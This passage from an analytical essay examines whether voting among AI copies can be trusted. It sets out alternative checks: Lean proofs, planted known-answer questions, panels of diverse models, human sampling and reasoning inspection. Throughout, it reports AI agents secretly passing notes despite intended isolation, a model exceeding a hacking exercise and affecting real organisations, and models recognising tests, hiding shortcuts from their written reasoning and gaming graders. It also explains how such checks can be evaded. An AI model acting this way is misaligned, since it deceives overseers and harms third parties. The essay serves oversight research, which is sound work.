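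The agents coordinated by exchanging tens of thousands of messages, dividing up the work and developing rules for approving or vetoing each other's actions. They still got in each other's way. One accidentally impersonated another, and one allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a risky step. Their joint project was complicated and evidently took a lot of communication. Giving the same wrong answer to one question takes much less, so the agents' difficulties on the board do not show that copies would fail at it.

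A few details suggest that copies can have a lot in common before they communicate. Two agents set up message boards about five hours apart, and the second agent didn't know about the first board. Two others separately came up with the idea of personal mailboxes. Agents also seemed to understand messages that lacked the context an outsider would need. METR suggests they may have been able to fill it in because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. These are anecdotes from a very large record, and the agents' shared surroundings, as well as their shared weights, could explain the similarities. Still, they are what one would expect if copies tend to arrive at the same solutions.

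The incident also gives reason to doubt the assumption that copies in a vote cannot talk to each other. OpenAI had intended these agents to be isolated. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), company executives said that agents had left notes for each other even before the July board, as early as May, when researchers gave them training tasks that should have been impossible. An overseer who relies on separate copies has to keep them separate, and the copies may be looking for ways to communicate.

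The investigators faced a similar problem. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR reports that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described an act without mentioning that it was plainly malicious and deceptive, and a second agent, asked to review the same act, suggested that the first had made it sound too concerning. METR noticed no outright lies but was not confident that it would have detected them.

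## Which checks do not depend on the number of copies

METR's investigators read much of the July record through a model that had taken part in the attack, and consulting more copies of that model would not have made its summaries more trustworthy. An overseer in that position needs a check that does not depend on how many copies agree. Several such checks exist, though none covers every question. They rely on things the copies do not control, such as the rules of logic or an answer the overseer already has.

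### Proofs that a program can check

The clearest case is a mathematical proof checked by computer. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) have a real part of ½, except those at the negative even numbers. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. A computer checked every step of the proof, so nobody had to trust Claude for any of it.

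This was possible because the proof was in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand. Every step of a Lean proof has to follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. A program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

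Suppose someone wants to prove that the square of an odd number is odd. By definition, an odd number has the form 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1 and is therefore also odd. If the prover wrote 2(2k² + k) + 1 instead, whether by mistake or to mislead, a proof checker would return an error because that expression does not equal 4k² + 4k + 1.

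The prover's intentions therefore do not affect whether a proof is valid. A deceptive model could withhold a proof, but it could not make a false step valid by having a thousand copies vouch for it. Voting would almost certainly go wrong somewhere in a very long proof anyway. If copies voted on each line of a ten-million-line proof, and each vote had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that every vote was right would be about one in 22,000.

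The checking program can have a bug or run on a faulty computer. Redundancy helps here, because separate checking programs on separate machines have no shared aim that would coordinate their errors. Lean makes this practical because the part that checks whether each step is valid is a small program that other people can rewrite from scratch.

Such a program cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. For example, a theorem that begins "for every whole number that is both even and odd" is true whatever comes next, because there are no such numbers, and Lean would accept a proof of it. A subtly wrong definition of the zeta function could cause a similar problem that is harder to notice. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had already written the definitions and the formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe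 how they added both to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, as they built up the theory of the zeta function. Anyone checking the proof could therefore compare what it proved with a statement that Claude had no part in writing. People still have to read that statement and the definitions it depends on, but that is much less work than reading the proof.

The greater limitation is that few questions can be stated formally. A program can add up the shopkeeper's receipts, and it could confirm every move in MAKER's solution to the Towers of Hanoi. But there are no axioms from which it could determine whether a payment for photo storage was a business expense, or whether a set of findings shows that an AI system is safe. When a question has many parts, it makes sense to have a program check the parts it can and to look for other safeguards for the rest.

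### Questions with known answers

An overseer who cannot check every answer may still know some of them. The shopkeeper could classify fifty receipts personally and mix them in with the others. If the copies get several of these wrong, the shopkeeper knows there is a problem. A wrong answer to a known question is as easy to detect when five copies agree on it as when one copy gives it.

The difficulty is that the model must not recognise the planted questions. If it errs deliberately on a fraction q of questions, planted or not, about 3/q planted ones give a 95% chance of catching it, as before. Now suppose that it recognises a share a of the planted questions and answers those honestly. Each planted question then catches an error with probability q(1 − a), so the overseer needs about

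3 / (q(1 − a))

of them. The table gives the result for a model that errs deliberately on one question in a hundred.

| Planted questions the model recognises | Planted questions needed |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| 50% | 600 |
| 90% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 30,000 |
| All | No number is enough |

A planted question, however well disguised, can expose a model only if the model would deliberately answer it wrong. A model that lies only about one company's products will classify any number of coffee receipts correctly. An overseer who doesn't know the model's aim can't tell which questions it would answer wrong, and does best to draw the planted questions at random from real ones.

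If the model really cannot tell which questions are planted, the check can also deter it. Let c be the share of tempting questions to which the overseer knows the answer, g what the model gains from an unnoticed error, and L what it loses by being caught. An error is worthwhile only if

(1 − c)g > cL.

If c is 5%, the model does better to answer honestly when its loss from exposure would be more than 19 times its gain from the error. This threshold does not depend on the number of copies. But the calculation assumes that the model weighs its chances in this way and has something to lose, and neither is certain.

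Whether current models can tell tests from real use is in dispute. Kimi K2.6 misbehaved far more often when it believed what the prompt told it about its situation. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection, the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer Claude models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. The two explanations predict the same test results but very different conduct in use, so running the same test on more copies would not help to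 decide between them.

METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with the report mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, since a model that notices a test may behave differently in it. Training can add to the problem. Developers publish their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks.

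### Models of different origin

An overseer can put different models on the panel instead of checking copies of one model against known answers. Drexler recommends this as a defence against collusion. It helps somewhat with unintentional errors, since models from different developers share fewer errors than copies do. Choosing models that are as unlike each other as possible might help more.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a way of choosing them. They collected repeated answers to 100 open-ended chat prompts from 38 models and used a file-compression program to measure how differently the models put their answers together. Such a program saves space by exploiting patterns it has already met in a text. If C(x) is the length of answer x after compression, and xy is the two answers run together,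 the distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two answers each compress to 400 bytes. If they have nothing in common, they take about 800 bytes when compressed together, and the distance is 1. If the second repeats the first, they take little more than 400 bytes, and the distance is close to 0. Two answers can also seem alike because they have similar lengths and use the same characters. Tieman and Markou therefore repeated the measurement after shuffling each answer, and kept only the part of the distance that the shuffled versions did not predict.

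Tieman and Markou then ranked all 501,942 possible panels of five models by diversity and took the top 200. These panels voted on ten benchmarks whose questions were not used in the selection, and an answer needed three of the five votes. They were compared with other panels whose members were about equally accurate. The diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about 10% fewer than the comparison panels' 12.7. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 per 100 compared with 71.6.

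| Change per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | +0.8 | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −1.2 | −4.3 | +5.5 |

Wrong answers fell on every benchmark, and correct answers rose on all but Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. Wrong answers fell the most there, but correct answers fell too. The panels were right on only 11 or 12 percent of these questions, so most of the majorities they formed were wrong. Diversity seems to have broken up many wrong majorities and a few right ones. That is still an improvement for anyone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

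The overall gain is modest for a search through half a million panels, probably because there was little diversity to find. Tieman and Markou also calculated each panel's effective number of distinct members, which can range from 1 to 5 for a panel of five. A panel needed only about 2.07 to be among the top 200. They suspect that developers' data and methods have converged, and that some developers may have trained their models on the output of other developers' models. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning, a more obvious kind of diversity, removed less than half as many wrong answers.

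There is little reason to assume that the benefit carries over to deliberate errors. Tieman and Markou measured diversity on ordinary chat prompts, where a strategically deceptive model has no reason to behave unusually. They measured something like writing habits. Models with similar habits may plausibly make similar honest mistakes, but they could still have different aims, and models that write very differently could both aim to help the same software company prosper. The benchmarks could not reveal shared aims either, since a model stands to gain little from a wrong answer to an exam question. Tieman and Markou limit their conclusions to questions with fixed answers.

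Models of different origin can still protect against deliberate error if only a minority of the panel has a deceptive aim, because the rest can outvote that minority or at least disagree with it openly. This protection depends on how many separate chances there were for such an aim to arise. Five models that acquired the same aim from a common source count as one chance, even if they write very differently.

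### People checking a sample

People differ more from a language model than other models do, and they can examine real answers as well as planted ones. After the copies have answered, the shopkeeper can check a hundred of the thousand receipts at random. The copies cannot tell from a question whether its receipt will be checked, because the shopkeeper has not yet drawn the sample when they answer.

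If the votes went wrong on D receipts and the shopkeeper checks a share s of them all, the chance of finding at least one error is about

1 − (1 − s)ᴰ.

Checking a tenth of the receipts finds at least one error 96% of the time when there are thirty errors, but only 10% of the time when there is one. This is a serious weakness because one deliberate error is enough to make the total wrong.

Many overseers together are more likely to catch a deliberate error than one alone. Suppose fifty shopkeepers use the same model, which puts one deliberate error in each shop's accounts, and each shopkeeper checks a tenth of the receipts. The chance that at least one of them finds an error is 99.5%. Because every copy of the model has the same weights, an error found in one shop is a warning to all the others, provided the shopkeepers share what they find. But by then most of the shops already have wrong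 accounts, so sampling suits mistakes that people can correct later and is a poor defence against irreversible harm.

A reviewer must also be able to recognise an error. The shopkeeper remembers taking family photos, but someone reading an agent's record of a long technical task has no such memory to rely on, and there may be far too much to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts to save time, and the agents missed a set that contained a fourth incident. If each of the first three incidents had occupied one transcript, a person reading 1,000 of the 141,000 at random would have had about a 2% chance of coming across any of them.

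Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. One person spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would have needed nearly 400 working years. At this scale, people mostly read what a model has selected for them, so the quality of their review depends on the model. In this case, the reviewing model belonged to the same family as the models under investigation.

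### Evidence about why a model gave an answer

A different approach is to examine a single copy for the cause of its answer. If a model has decided to mislead, the decision may leave traces in its written reasoning or internal activity, and agreement from other copies does not remove them. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs, but that such records help only if the model cannot tamper with them.

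Training can weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the discussed shortcuts would have wrongly concluded that the penalty had worked. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

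Grading pressure on a model's reasoning is hard to avoid altogether. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, has a section headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". If a model has learned to leave something out of its reasoning, so has every copy. Reading more transcripts may then make the overseer more confident without revealing anything new. When a model gives a short answer such as "business" without writing out any reasoning, the overseer has no reasoning to read.

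Internal activity is available even then. But Tan et al. and Gorbett et al. trained their classifiers on ordinary mistakes, and a detector for deliberate errors needs examples of deliberate errors. Researchers mostly get these by instructing or training a model to deceive, and deception that arose by itself might look different inside the model.

### How much developers rely on such safeguards

In untrusted monitoring, a model that might itself be deceptive checks the work of another model, often a copy of itself. This method therefore relies on safeguards other than the number of monitors.

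Some information about how strong those safeguards are in practice is public. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. In support, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in some situations. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

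METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

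The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication or redact passages, though it made no redactions. If the reviewers are right, the reassurance depends mainly on what the models cannot yet do. That part of the argument will weaken as the models improve, and better monitoring would have to compensate.

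Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in Google tests built to tempt it to do so. This is welcome evidence, and a failure would have been alarming. But the developer ran the tests itself, and a model might pass by recognising that it is being tested. Google takes that possibility seriously, and the chemical and biological part of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. In rare cases during training, the model also tried to game its grading. That is much less serious than sabotage, but if a model sometimes adapts its behaviour to whatever the grader rewards, its good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret.
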